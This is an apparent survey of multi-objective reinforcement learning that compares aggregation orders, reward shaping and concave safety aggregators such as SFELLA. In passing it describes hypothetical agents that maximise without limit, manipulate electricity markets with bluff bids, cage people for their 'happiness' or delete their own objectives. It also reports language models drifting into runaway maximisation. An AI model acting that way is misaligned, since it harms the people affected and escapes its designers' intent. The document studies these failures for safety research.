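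Summing rewards over time and averaging over random outcomes are also forms of aggregation, so they add two layers to the one that combines the objectives. These two steps can be done in either order, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. A weighted sum of the objectives can also come before or after either step without changing the result. Moving a non-linear function such as the minimum generally does change the result, so the designer has to choose at which stage to apply it.

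Suppose an episode has ten steps, and at each step the agent can collect (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4). The table gives the undiscounted scores of four policies.

| Policy | Minimum at each step, then added up | Minimum of each episode's totals, then averaged | Minimum of the average totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always collect (0.4, 0.4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
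| Toss a coin at every step | 0 | 3.77 | 5 |
| Toss a coin once and repeat that choice | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Taking the minimum at each step favours a steady policy that serves both objectives at once, while taking the minimum of the episode's totals favours a policy that alternates between them. If the totals are averaged over many episodes before taking the minimum, alternating scores the same as tossing a coin at the start of each episode and neglecting one objective throughout.

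Applying the minimum later never lowers a policy's score, because a surplus at one step or in one episode can then make up for a shortfall in another. Applying the maximum later never raises the score. For example, alternation earns 10 if the designer takes the maximum at each step, but only 5 if they take the maximum of the totals.

### Average first or combine first?

Researchers have named the two orders that apply to whole episodes. Let G be the list of returns from one episode, u the function that combines them, and E the average over random outcomes.

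- Scalarised expected returns (SER) means averaging first and then combining: u(E[G]).
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) means combining first and then averaging: E[u(G)].

Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, recommends SER when the user cares about many runs taken together, such as when a commuter uses a navigation system every day and wants a short average journey over months. ESR suits cases where each run matters by itself, such as when a patient has only one chance to choose a treatment.

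Many methods for balancing a single agent's objectives use SER. Mandal and Gan, Park and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues maximise the welfare of average returns. Welfare Q-learning, from Fan and colleagues, is designed to maximise the average welfare of individual episodes, which is ESR.

A designer can check how much a policy relies on averaging between episodes by computing its SER and ESR scores. If u is concave, the SER score is at least as high as the ESR score, and the difference comes entirely from variation between episodes. The difference is 5 for the single coin toss in the table and zero for alternation.

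The choice matters less when chance evens out within an episode. An agent that tosses a coin at every step gets an ESR score of 3.77 over ten steps, about 75% of its SER score of 5. Over 100 steps, its ESR score is about 46, close to its SER score of 50 and above the steady policy's 40.

The averages also run over starting states. Rodriguez-Soto proves that a random start is equivalent to adding a single initial state from which the agent moves at random to one of the original starting states. An agent can therefore look balanced under SER even if it serves only the first objective from half of its starting states and only the second from the other half.

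### Taking turns within an episode

A minimum at each step rules out taking turns. This is appropriate when later service can't make up for a gap. If one ventilation system serves two operating theatres, extra air in the first theatre at noon does not make up for stale air in the second.

In other problems, taking turns is the only way to serve everyone. The taxi in Fan and colleagues' experiment carries one passenger at a time, so it can serve only one pair of places at once. Taking the minimum score at each step would give zero whatever the taxi did, so the agent would have nothing to learn from.

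Discounting also affects whether alternating is worthwhile, because the objective that goes second receives all its rewards one step later. In the ten-step example, alternation beats the steady policy on the minimum of the discounted totals only if the discount factor is above ⅔. At 0.9, alternation scores 3.09 and the steady policy 2.61, but at 0.5 they score 0.67 and 0.80.

A designer can give a reward at every step and still let a team work on one objective after another by including past results in the score. In the tag game of Amir and colleagues, a chaser's effort on an escapee stays at 1 after a catch, so the team can catch one escapee and then the other even though the reward takes a minimum at every step.

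Another way is to reward the agent, at each step, with the increase in the minimum of its totals so far. If the agent alternates, the totals go from (1, 0) to (1, 1) to (2, 1) to (2, 2), and it receives 1 at every second step. Over ten steps it receives 5, which equals the minimum of the final totals. But calculating this reward requires a record of what the agent has already collected.

### Why the agent needs a memory

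In the ten-step example, the agent faces the same three options at every step. If it can't remember what it has collected or count the steps, it can't alternate, and the best it can do under ESR is collect (0.4, 0.4) every time, for a score of 4. With a memory, it can alternate and score 5.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example where memory doubles the average score, which is based on the smaller of the two reward totals. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and always leads to the same state, where the agent chooses between another (4, 0) and another (0, 4). An agent that remembers the first reward picks the other one, ends with (4, 4) and scores 4 every time. An agent that sees only the current state ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8) half the time, so its average score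 is 2.

The usual solution is to make the policy depend on an augmented state, which combines the current state with the discounted sum of rewards so far in the episode.

Memory is less important under SER. In the same example, an agent that tosses a coin at the second step has average returns of (4, 4), so it scores 4 without remembering anything. According to Rodriguez-Soto, for any policy with memory there is a policy without memory that has the same average returns from a given starting state, though it may have to choose at random. If the agent can't randomise, memory can still help, because an agent that always makes the same second choice averages (2, 6) or (6, 2) and scores 2.

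Vamplew and Foale make an exception for fully deterministic environments, because the agent then always reaches a given state with the same past rewards. This holds only if the agent never returns to a state with different reward totals. The ten-step example is fully deterministic, but the agent still needs some memory to take turns.

### Rewards after deployment

Unlike an ordinary agent with a fixed policy, an agent with an augmented state still needs rewards after training, because it has to keep its running totals up to date. Vamplew and Foale say earlier work had overlooked this practical drawback.

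Calculating rewards while an agent is in use is easy in a video game or in online trading, where the same program can calculate them during training and afterwards. It is harder for robots. Vamplew and Foale cite projects in which robots learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids. The robots acted on what they saw, but the researchers needed extra equipment such as thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to calculate the rewards. With an augmented state, a robot would need that equipment wherever it worked, and a broken reward sensor could disrupt its behaviour even if its cameras still worked. Agents that train in a simulator may have a similar problem if their rewards use the simulator's internal variables, which nobody can measure in the real world.

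Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. This should be easier than learning a reward from human preferences, since the true rewards are available as examples during training.

But a predicted reward may not be good enough for ESR. In their example, the model learns that the first step gives an average reward of (2, 2), although the true reward is never (2, 2). An agent that learned its policy from the true rewards has never encountered a total of (2, 2) in the second state. Whatever it chooses there, it will be wrong half the time and score 2 on average.

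They then add a second route that always ends with (3, 3). An agent that can see its rewards should take the first route and earn 4, while an agent that can't should take the second and earn 3. If rewards will be unavailable after deployment, they therefore recommend using the model's predictions during training as well, so that the agent learns the policy that suits deployment.

The argument rests on constructed examples, not experiments, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The model's inputs are the current state, the action and the next state. If the next state reveals which reward the agent received, the model can reproduce that reward exactly and the problem disappears.

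### When is there a best policy?

Under SER, some utility functions have no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example in which the agent chooses between returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The utility is half the first return plus the second, with a bonus of 1 if the first return is above zero. If the agent chooses (1, 0) with probability p, it scores 2 − p/2 when p is above zero, but only 1 when p is zero. The agent can therefore always improve its score by making p smaller, as long as p stays above zero.

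The jump at zero causes the problem because it encourages the agent to serve the objective as little as possible, even though a designer might add such a bonus to prevent neglect. A definite minimum is safer. If the bonus requires a first return of at least 0.1, the best policy sets p to 0.1 and scores 1.95.

Rodriguez-Soto proves that, under SER, a best policy exists for each starting state if the utility function is continuous and the environment has finitely many states and actions. This result covers the minimum, Nash welfare, the generalised Gini function and the power means on nonnegative returns. Without continuity, a best policy may not exist under either criterion, even if utility always rises when any return rises.

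For ESR, Rodriguez-Soto claims that a continuous utility function guarantees a best policy that needs no memory. This assumes, without proof, that every return an agent with memory can obtain is also possible for some agent without it. Vamplew and Foale's first example contradicts the claim even though it satisfies the assumption. Its utility function, the minimum, is continuous, and an agent without memory can obtain every possible return by choosing at random. But such an agent scores 2 on average, while one with memory scores 4. The proof compares only policies without memory, so it cannot show that one of them is best overall.

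### The best plan can change along the way

A policy that is best from the start may not be best from a later state. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent first receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). The utility is the sum of the squared totals. From the start, the totals are (1, 6) and (5, 4), which score 37 and 41, so the agent should choose (4, 4). An agent that begins at the second state compares 36 with 32 and should choose (0, 6).

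Rodriguez-Soto calls such policies contradictory and warns that algorithms checking only the starting state won't detect them. Under SER, one policy is best from every state if the utility is a weighted sum, or any strictly increasing function of one. Under ESR, Rodriguez-Soto proves this only for weighted sums, with or without an added constant.

Even with a single objective, the best choice under ESR can depend on the reward already received. In one example, an agent receives 10 and then chooses between a sure 19 and an even chance of 30 or 10. With a suitable increasing utility function, it prefers the gamble, but an agent that starts at the second state, without the initial 10, prefers the sure 19.

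Whether this is a defect depends on whether past rewards should count. If they should, the conflict disappears under ESR once the agent evaluates future rewards together with those it has already received.

Under SER, a conflict can remain even with a perfect memory. Suppose the score is the minimum of the two average returns, and chance puts the agent in one of two rooms with equal probability. In the left room it can collect (10, 0) or (4, 4), and in the right room (0, 10) or (4, 4). The best plan is to take (10, 0) on the left and (0, 10) on the right, for average returns of (5, 5). But once the agent is in the left room, (4, 4) has a higher minimum than (10, 0). To keep to the plan, the agent must also count the returns it would have collected in the other room.

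### Which preferences can a utility function express?

Some people rank outcomes in a way that no utility function can reproduce for every possible pair. A common example is a strict priority, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties".

Designers often need only the best policy, not the full ranking. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with three outcomes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first objective has priority. The weighted sum 10x + y correctly selects (1, 1). But the weight has to suit the problem. If the options were (1, 0) and (0.95, 1), the same sum would give 10 and 10.5 and wrongly select the second. The first objective would need a weight above 20.

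Rodriguez-Soto states that for any preference that can compare any two options, contains no cycles and has a best policy from every state, there should be a utility function with exactly the same best policies. The function in the proof gives a positive score to the best result from each state and zero to everything else. Someone would have to know the best policies in advance to write this function down, and it would give a learning agent no credit for getting closer to them.

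The result also does not hold in general for ESR. Suppose a designer prefers a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to either outcome for certain, because the toss gives both objectives an equal chance. ESR scores any lottery between the two outcomes as a weighted average of their utilities, so the fair toss cannot score higher than both. If the outcomes have equal utility, every toss between them scores the same, however biased it is. SER can express the designer's preference, for example by using the minimum of the two objectives' averages.

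### Shaping several objectives

With one objective, potential-based shaping lowers every policy's return by the potential of the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Mannion and colleagues extend this to several objectives by giving each its own potential. The return on each objective then shifts by the same amount for every policy. Any policy that dominated another still does, and the Pareto front contains the same policies.

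When an episode ends, the potential of the final state adds a term that may differ between policies. The designer therefore has to either set that potential to zero or add one last move to a state with zero potential, for which the agent receives only the shaping reward.

Even when the Pareto front is preserved, a non-linear aggregator may select a different policy from it. Suppose two policies have returns of (4, 4) and (3, 6), so the first has the higher minimum. Subtracting starting potentials of 0 and 3 changes the returns to (4, 1) and (3, 3), and the second now has the higher minimum. Equal starting potentials do not change which policy has the higher minimum, but they can change which has the higher Nash welfare, the product of the returns. For returns of (4, 4) and (2, 9), the products are 16 and 18, but subtracting starting potentials of 1 changes them to 9 and 8. Adding the starting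 potentials back before combining the returns prevents both reversals.

Difference evaluations, which credit each agent with what its own action adds, have the same weakness. Mannion, Duggan and Howley proved in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2017) that these evaluations preserve the order of an agent's actions on each objective separately. But they do so by subtracting a fixed amount from each objective, so the action with the higher minimum can change, as in the example with (4, 4) and (3, 6).

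### Why shaping fails inside a minimum at each step

If the aggregator acts at each step, shaping can change which policy is best, even when the potentials are zero at both the start and the end. Suppose route A gives rewards of (0, 1) and then (1, 0), while route B gives (0.4, 0.4) and then (0, 0). If the aggregator takes the minimum at each step and there is no discounting, A totals 0 and B totals 0.4.

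Now the designer gives the middle state of route A a potential of 1 on the first objective. This adds 1 to that objective at the first step and subtracts 1 at the second.

| Route | Rewards after shaping | Minimum at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), then (0, 0) | 1, then 0 | 1 |
| B | (0.4, 0.4), then (0, 0) | 0.4, then 0 | 0.4 |

Shaping raises A's score from 0 to 1 and reverses the choice. The additions cancel in each objective's total, but the minimum is taken before the rewards are summed. If the designer wanted to prevent turn-taking, the shaped reward no longer does so.

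A poorly chosen potential can also penalise steady service. If the designer applies the same +1 and −1 to route B instead, its rewards become (1.4, 0.4) and (−1, 0). The minimums are 0.4 and −1, so B's total falls from 0.4 to −0.6.

The solution is to take the minimum first and then add the shaping reward to the result. There is then only one reward, so the usual guarantee applies. Mannion and colleagues note that their proof also covers shaping after scalarisation. They expect this to suit strongly correlated objectives, and separate potentials to suit weakly correlated ones.

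### Early experiments with shaping

In 2017, Mannion and colleagues published the first experiments on potential-based shaping with several objectives. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine searches a grid with ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. The two objectives are saving time and finding a valuable treasure. The researchers trained agents with 100 different weighted sums of these objectives and repeated the experiment 30 times.

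Without shaping, the agents ended up with only two of the ten policies on the Pareto front, those that reach the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. A helpful potential sped up learning and a misleading one slowed it, but neither changed the final policies. With the helpful potential, the agents tried more of the front during training but later abandoned the additional policies. When the treasure values were changed so that weighted sums could select all ten policies, the agents learned all ten, with either potential or without shaping. These results support the guarantee and show that shaping doesn't overcome the limits of a weighted sum.

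Teams behaved differently in a simulated power station, where nine agents each controlled a generator and a tenth generator made up any shortfall. The reward was a weighted sum of fuel cost, emissions and penalties for exceeding the tenth generator's limits. The researchers tested potentials that encouraged high output, low output, or high output from some generators and low output from others. The table gives average results over 240,000 simulated hours after training, from 30 runs.

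| Potential | Cost (billion dollars) | Emissions (billion pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| High output | 27.5 | 3.89 |
| Mixed | 28.0 | 3.82 |
| None | 28.2 | 4.06 |
| Low output | 29.6 | 5.68 |

The high-output potential led to the lowest cost and the mixed potential to the lowest emissions, although the weights were the same throughout. The low-output potential increased emissions by 40% compared with no shaping.

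This is compatible with the theory, because potential-based shaping preserves a team's set of Nash equilibria (combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own) but does not determine which one the team reaches. A designer who adds shaping only to speed up learning may therefore also change how well the team serves each objective.

### When one objective pays late

A related problem arises when some objectives give rewards at every step and others only at the end of the episode. In *PRISM*, van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this on four simulated robots by withholding the first objective's rewards until the episode ended. Agents trained with CAPQL, the entropy-based algorithm of Lu and colleagues, tended to concentrate on the objectives that still gave rewards at every step.

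PRISM trains a network to spread the late reward over the steps of the episode. The network predicts each step's share from the state, the action and the rewards for the other objectives, and learns to make the shares for an episode add up to the true total. PRISM also penalises policies that don't respond to mirror-image situations with mirror-image actions.

The table gives the hypervolume over ten trials, with standard errors. The units differ between robots.

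| Robot | Reward at every step | Late reward | Late reward with PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.30 ± 0.13 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 1.58 ± 0.05 |
| Walker2D | 4.21 ± 0.11 | 3.34 ± 0.16 | 4.77 ± 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 ± 0.20 | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 2.25 ± 0.18 |
| Swimmer | 1.21 ± 0.00 | 1.09 ± 0.02 | 1.21 ± 0.00 |

Delaying one reward reduced hypervolume by 10% to 43%. PRISM recovered this loss on all four robots and exceeded the original hypervolume on three. Part of the improvement came from the mirror penalty, since removing it lowered performance on all four. Spreading the delayed reward evenly over all steps, while keeping the penalty, gave moderate results.

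van der Knaap and colleagues say that their method preserves the optimal policy, and they base this on earlier theory about reward shaping. Their own main theorems concern how well results carry over to new episodes. The network does not use a potential, so the guarantee of Mannion and colleagues does not apply to it.

Spreading a reward across steps also changes its discounted value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives after 1,000 steps keeps about 0.004% of its value, so moving it earlier gives that objective far more weight. Without discounting, accurate predictions would leave each episode's totals unchanged, and both SER and ESR would rank policies the same way as before. A minimum taken at each step would still depend on how the network divided the reward between steps.

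## Can a reward for balance make an agent safer, and how can it backfire?

A concave outer aggregator can make an agent safer because each further gain on an objective adds less reward, while each further loss removes more. The agent then has less reason to pursue one objective at the expense of the rest. But this protects only the objectives the designer included. It also depends on seemingly minor choices, such as which outcome counts as zero and what units the scores use. If those choices are wrong, the agent can earn more reward for the lopsided outcome the designer wanted to prevent, or even for doing worse.

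### The argument against a single unbounded objective

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising a reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. In one of their examples, an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it may learn to predict tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or set up a company. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) point out that this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. The pebble reward has no term that penalises such behaviour.

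Their more ordinary example is software agents that trade home-generated electricity for households. These agents could cut their owners' bills by manipulating the market or submitting bluff bids, and a reward based only on comfort and cost would encourage this.

In the forum post *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert propose giving the agent a separate reward for each thing that matters, including safety and ethics, and combining these in a utility function. They argue that each objective then acts as a safeguard against pursuing the others too far. For example, an agent that maximises happiness might confine people in a comfortable cage, but an objective for human autonomy would count against this.

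Whether an agent with separate objectives avoids harm depends on the aggregator that combines their scores. Suppose one policy scores 5 on pebbles and 5 on people's welfare, and another scores 100 and −20. If the agent adds the scores, the first policy gets 10 and the second gets 80, so it chooses the second, which harms people. If it takes the minimum, the policies get 5 and −20, so it chooses the first.

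### Objections and replies

A commenter on the post by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert asked whether the approach was just "single-objective RL with a more complicated objective". If V is the list of values and S the function that combines them, the agent maximises the single objective S(V). Smith replied that the label was a matter of semantics, but their agents learn a separate value for each objective and combine them only when choosing an action.

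The commenter said that keeping the values separate lets people inspect them and change how the agent combines them while it is running. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues illustrate the second advantage with a self-driving car. If fuel becomes more expensive, a car that has learned about fuel, time, comfort and safety separately can switch to a more economical policy without retraining. Both benefits are real, but neither depends on concavity, and an agent trained on a single concave reward would still be restrained by that reward's concavity.

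Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that supplying only a combined reward can also slow learning. Suppose the agent should maximise one objective as long as another meets a threshold at the end of the episode. The second objective may reach the threshold and later fall below it, so the system has to withhold the combined reward until the end and give the agent zero at every earlier step. However, a designer can avoid much of this delay by using each change in the combined score as the reward for that step, as with the running minimum described earlier.

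Another commenter accepted that an AI system needs a lot of information about human values, but asked why splitting the reward into several channels was especially interesting. Vamplew replied that a single reward is harder to specify correctly, makes the best trade-off hard or impossible to learn, and gives the agent no information about rewards it does not currently receive. Vamplew's case against a single reward is reasonable, but it leaves open how designers would find the right objectives. If they leave out autonomy, an agent with concave rewards for happiness and wealth has no direct reason to protect it.

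Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert acknowledge that adding objectives also creates problems. The number of ways objectives can combine grows exponentially, so the agent's behaviour may not become easier to predict. If its objectives conflict strongly, the agent may also have an incentive to modify or delete some of them. One proposed answer is to judge any such change by the agent's current objectives, under which deleting one should score badly, but Smith and colleagues regard the problem as unresolved.

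Other researchers propose that the agent treat conflicts between human values as uncertainty about what people want, and ask them when it is unsure. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, leave open whether this would remove the need for separate objectives.

### SFELLA, a loss-averse function

Smith and colleagues wanted an aggregator that protects the worst-served objective but still rewards progress on the others. Their main proposal is called SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion. It transforms each objective's value x and adds up the results:

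f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

The two parts meet at f(0) = 0, where both have a slope of 1. Above zero the slope is 1/(x + 1), so each further gain adds less. Below zero the slope is e^(−x), so each further loss subtracts more. A gain of 3 adds 1.39, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1. The function is concave throughout, which makes the sum Schur-concave.

Rolf's earlier function, MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), uses −e^(−x) for both gains and losses, so the value a gain can add has an upper limit. The table shows how large a gain on one objective must be to offset a loss on another, if both start at zero.

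| Loss | Plain sum | SFELLA | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.57 | No gain is enough |
| 2 | 2 | 594 | No gain is enough |
| 3 | 3 | About 194 million | No gain is enough |

Under MORE, no gain on a single other objective makes up for a loss of more than 0.69. Under SFELLA, a large enough gain always does, although the required gain soon becomes enormous as the loss grows. SFELLA therefore restrains an agent that seeks extreme gains, but it does not rule out every harmful trade. It also never stops rewarding further gains, so an agent with 99 pebbles still gets about 0.01 for the next one.

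### Thresholds and paralysis

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a thresholded method that Vamplew and others had developed for agents that should avoid side effects. The thresholded method first compares actions on the safety objective, but ignores any safety above a set threshold. If two actions tie, it chooses the one with better performance.

Suppose the safety threshold is 5 and each outcome is written as (performance, safety). The thresholded method ranks (1, 5) above (10, 4.9). It also ranks (8, 5) above (7.9, 50), because safety above the threshold doesn't count. SFELLA reverses both rankings. The threshold is better if 5 is a firm requirement, such as a legal limit, and SFELLA is better if safety matters by degrees and nobody knows where to put the threshold.

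Strict protection can also stop an agent from acting. Suppose one action changes two objectives by (3, −0.1), another changes them by (−0.1, 3), and doing nothing gives (0, 0). Under the minimum, each action scores −0.1 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does nothing. Under SFELLA, each action scores 1.28 and doing nothing still scores 0, so the agent acts. Strict protection is more likely to cause inaction when there are many objectives, because almost every useful action may harm at least one of them.

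Smith and colleagues call it decision paralysis. They suggest, but did not test, having the agent ask a human for help when the non-linear aggregator blocks an action that a plain sum would choose and the agent has no other usable plan.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA in four grid worlds where the agent had a main objective and an impact objective. In BreakableBottles, the agent delivers two bottles and may drop one if it carries both at once. In UnbreakableBottles, it can pick up a dropped bottle. In Doors, a shortcut leads through doors that the agent should close behind it. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box and can either push it permanently into a corner or take a longer route that keeps the move reversible.

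Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives average scores on a measure that was hidden from the agents and includes penalties for lasting damage.

| Task | Stage | SFELLA | Thresholded | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | During training | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| | After training | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| UnbreakableBottles | During training | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
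| | After training | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Doors | During training | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| | After training | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| Sokoban | During training | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |
| | After training | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

SFELLA scored higher than the thresholded method during training on three of the four tasks, and the two methods ended up level on those three. The early advantage matters if an agent has to learn in the real world, where its mistakes have consequences. But the advantage was clear only in BreakableBottles. In UnbreakableBottles, the plain sum did better than both methods.

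SFELLA failed badly in Sokoban, where it averaged 4.36. If every run ended with either the safe route, worth 40, or the damaging one, worth −4, only 19 of the 100 agents learned the safe route. Smith and colleagues suggest that an agent in this task may need to get the impact objective right before it pursues the main one.

The thresholded method learned slowly in BreakableBottles because it gives little weight to deliveries until it meets the impact threshold. In some runs, its score on the main objective levelled off at around episode 2,000 and did not catch up with SFELLA's until around episode 4,000. To test this explanation, the researchers rounded the values before applying SFELLA, which turns its smooth curve into steps. Rounding the impact values to whole numbers lowered the score during training to 4.08, and rounding them to the nearest 100 lowered it to 1.39. These drops support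 the idea that SFELLA learned faster because it responded to small changes.

The foraging tests compared SFELLA with MORE. The two functions led to similar behaviour in the original version, where an agent needs food and drink, and collecting either one uses up some of the other. Smith and colleagues then added gold, which does not get used up. When a gold tile gave a reward of 0.1 per step, both agents almost ignored it. When the reward was 1.6, the SFELLA agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, against 40 for the MORE agent, and gave up a little food and drink.

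The MORE agent visited the gold less often once the gold's value rose above 0.2 to 0.4, because extra gold soon adds almost nothing under MORE. Raising an objective from 3 to 10 adds 0.05 under MORE and 1.01 under SFELLA. Smith and colleagues count SFELLA's greater response to gold as an advantage, but it is also a weakness for safety, because a large enough gain can offset a loss.

These tests date from 2022 and used small environments with at most three objectives. They show how the functions behave in simple cases, but they are weak evidence about more capable agents.

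### Later tests, including language models

Later work by Pihlakas focused on objectives with a target value, such as body temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. Under SFELLA, more of an objective is always at least slightly better, so it can't represent a target unless the designer first converts each value into its distance from that target. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) presents eight main benchmark environments built around such targets, diminishing returns and resource sharing between agents.

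Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested language models on tasks of this kind, with observations in a simplified format. They report systematic failures that resemble a runaway optimiser, with the models drifting towards maximising a single measure without limit. In a summary of the work, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that the old worry about unbounded maximisation clearly still applies to language models. The models failed at different points in a run, but their actions after that usually followed a typical pattern.

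These experiments support the concern behind concave rewards, since they show that a model can stop balancing its objectives even when the task calls for balance. They tested how language models behave without comparing the effects of different training rewards, so they don't show that training on a concave reward would prevent the failure.

Other researchers have also found that language models trade one goal against another. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) introduces the MisalignTrade benchmark and reports trade-offs of 12% to 34% between dimensions of alignment for general-purpose, fine-tuned and open-weight models. These figures don't show which aggregator would reduce the trade-offs.

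### Moving the zero point

Even if concave rewards work in principle, small changes to the scores can stop them from working as intended. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) warns engineers against treating the combining formula as a neutral last step, because formulas differ in how far they let success on one criterion compensate for failure on another. In one comparison, a rule against undesirable values largely determined the chosen design, even after a rule favouring a reference design was added. The examples below, which are calculations rather than experimental results, show how an aggregator can reverse a designer's intention.

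The geometric mean of (4, 4) is 4 and that of (1, 9) is 3, so the balanced outcome ranks higher. If a designer adds 10 to every score, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, the outcomes become (14, 14) and (11, 19). Their geometric means are 14 and 14.46, so the uneven outcome now ranks higher. The order changes once the added constant exceeds 3.5.

The slope of the geometric mean G with respect to a score x_i is G/(n·x_i), where n is the number of scores. At (1, 9), a small improvement in the lower score is therefore worth nine times as much as the same improvement in the higher one. Adding a constant of 10 to both scores gives (11, 19), where it is worth only 1.7 times as much. As the constant grows, the geometric mean behaves more like a plain mean, which favours (1, 9) because its total is larger.

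Subtracting a constant can be worse, because it can make both scores negative, and the product of two negative scores is positive. An agent rewarded with the product would get 9 for (−3, −3) and only 4 for (2, 2).

SFELLA has a similar weakness. It gives (4, 4) a score of 3.22 and (1, 9) a score of 3.00, but adding 10 to every value reverses their ranking, with scores of 5.42 and 5.48. MORE's ranking stays the same because adding a constant c to every value multiplies its total by e^(−c). The minimum and log-sum-exp also keep their rankings, since adding c to every value adds c to the result.

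In SFELLA, zero is meant to separate losses from gains, so that the agent can compare an action with doing nothing. The choice of zero therefore matters. If a river is already polluted, for example, the designer has to decide whether leaving it as it is counts as zero or as a loss. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list this choice among their open questions.

### Changing the units

An agent that maximises the minimum score prefers (4, 5) to (6, 3), because 4 is greater than 3. If a designer doubles the second score, for example by counting half-hours instead of hours, the scores become (4, 10) and (6, 6), and the agent now prefers the second outcome even though only the scale of one score has changed.

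The geometric mean avoids this problem. Doubling the second score multiplies every outcome's geometric mean by √2, so the ranking stays the same. But it is sensitive to where the zero point is set, as the previous example showed.

No aggregator can avoid both problems. Suppose an aggregator is symmetric, rises when both scores rise, and gives the same ranking whatever zero point and unit each score uses. By symmetry, (1, 3) and (3, 1) must tie. Replacing each first score x with x/2 + 3/2 and each second score y with 3y/2 − 1/2 turns the pair into (2, 4) and (3, 1), which must also tie. Then (1, 3) and (2, 4) must tie with each other, which is a contradiction because (2, 4) is better on both objectives. The designer therefore has to decide how the scores compare, whichever formula they use.

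The choice of unit matters especially with exponential functions. Under SFELLA, a loss recorded as 2 instead of 1 needs a gain of 594 instead of 4.57 to make up for it. Squaring, by contrast, shrinks losses smaller than 1. SEBA, another of Smith and colleagues' functions, uses −x² for safety objectives, so a loss of 10 counts as 100 but a loss of 0.1 counts as only 0.01.

In the grid-world tests, scores depended heavily on the scale of the impact values. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the impact values in Sokoban by 10, SFELLA's score after training rose from 4.36 to 40, the same as the thresholded method's. When they multiplied the impact values in BreakableBottles by 0.01, SFELLA's score after training fell from 36 to 7.01. But in UnbreakableBottles, where a dropped bottle does little harm, multiplying the impact values by 100 put too much weight on impact and lowered the score during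 training from 27.99 to 18.67 for SFELLA and from 27.09 to 14.60 for the thresholded method.

Smith and colleagues had expected SFELLA to cope better than the thresholded method when objectives were rescaled. In 16 tests that rescaled the impact objective, SFELLA was significantly better in six and worse in two according to their table, although their text gives five instead of six. In another 16 that rescaled the main objective, it was better in ten and worse in five, three of them in Sokoban. They describe the support for their prediction as mixed.

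SFELLA was designed for values mostly between −3 and 3, but the values in these tasks varied much more widely. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) had included a scaling factor for each objective in its formula but left all the factors at 1. The 2022 paper proposes scaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1, but does not test this either. This scaling would make the objectives' values comparable in size, but it would also give an average accident and an average delay similar weight, which few designers would want.

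### A task nobody can do

Suppose an agent has three tasks and the third is impossible, so its score is always 0. If the outer aggregator is the minimum, the total is 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to work on the other two tasks. The geometric mean has the same problem because it multiplies the scores together, and one of them is always 0.

A sum of concave functions, such as square roots or SFELLA, still lets the agent learn the other tasks when one is impossible. The reward's slope with respect to each score depends only on that score, so the impossible task adds a constant.

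A very hard but possible task can cause a different problem. Suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between an easy task, where effort e gives a score of e, and a hard task, where the same effort gives only 0.1e. The best division depends on the aggregator.

| Aggregator | Effort on the hard task | Hard task's score | Easy task's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 91% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
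| Sum of square roots | 9% | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Plain sum | 0% | 0 | 1 |

With the minimum as its aggregator, the agent gives up about nine tenths of the easy task's possible score to raise the hard task's score to 0.09. This trade-off may be right if the hard task is a vital safety check, but not if it is a minor feature that the system can barely provide.

A designer can reduce both problems by measuring each score as a share of what the agent could achieve on that task alone. In the example, the hard task's score would be multiplied by 10, and an agent maximising the minimum would then divide its effort equally. If a task is impossible, the designer has to remove it, or compare outcomes by their second-lowest score whenever their lowest scores are equal. Either remedy requires knowing what is achievable, which is often unclear before training.

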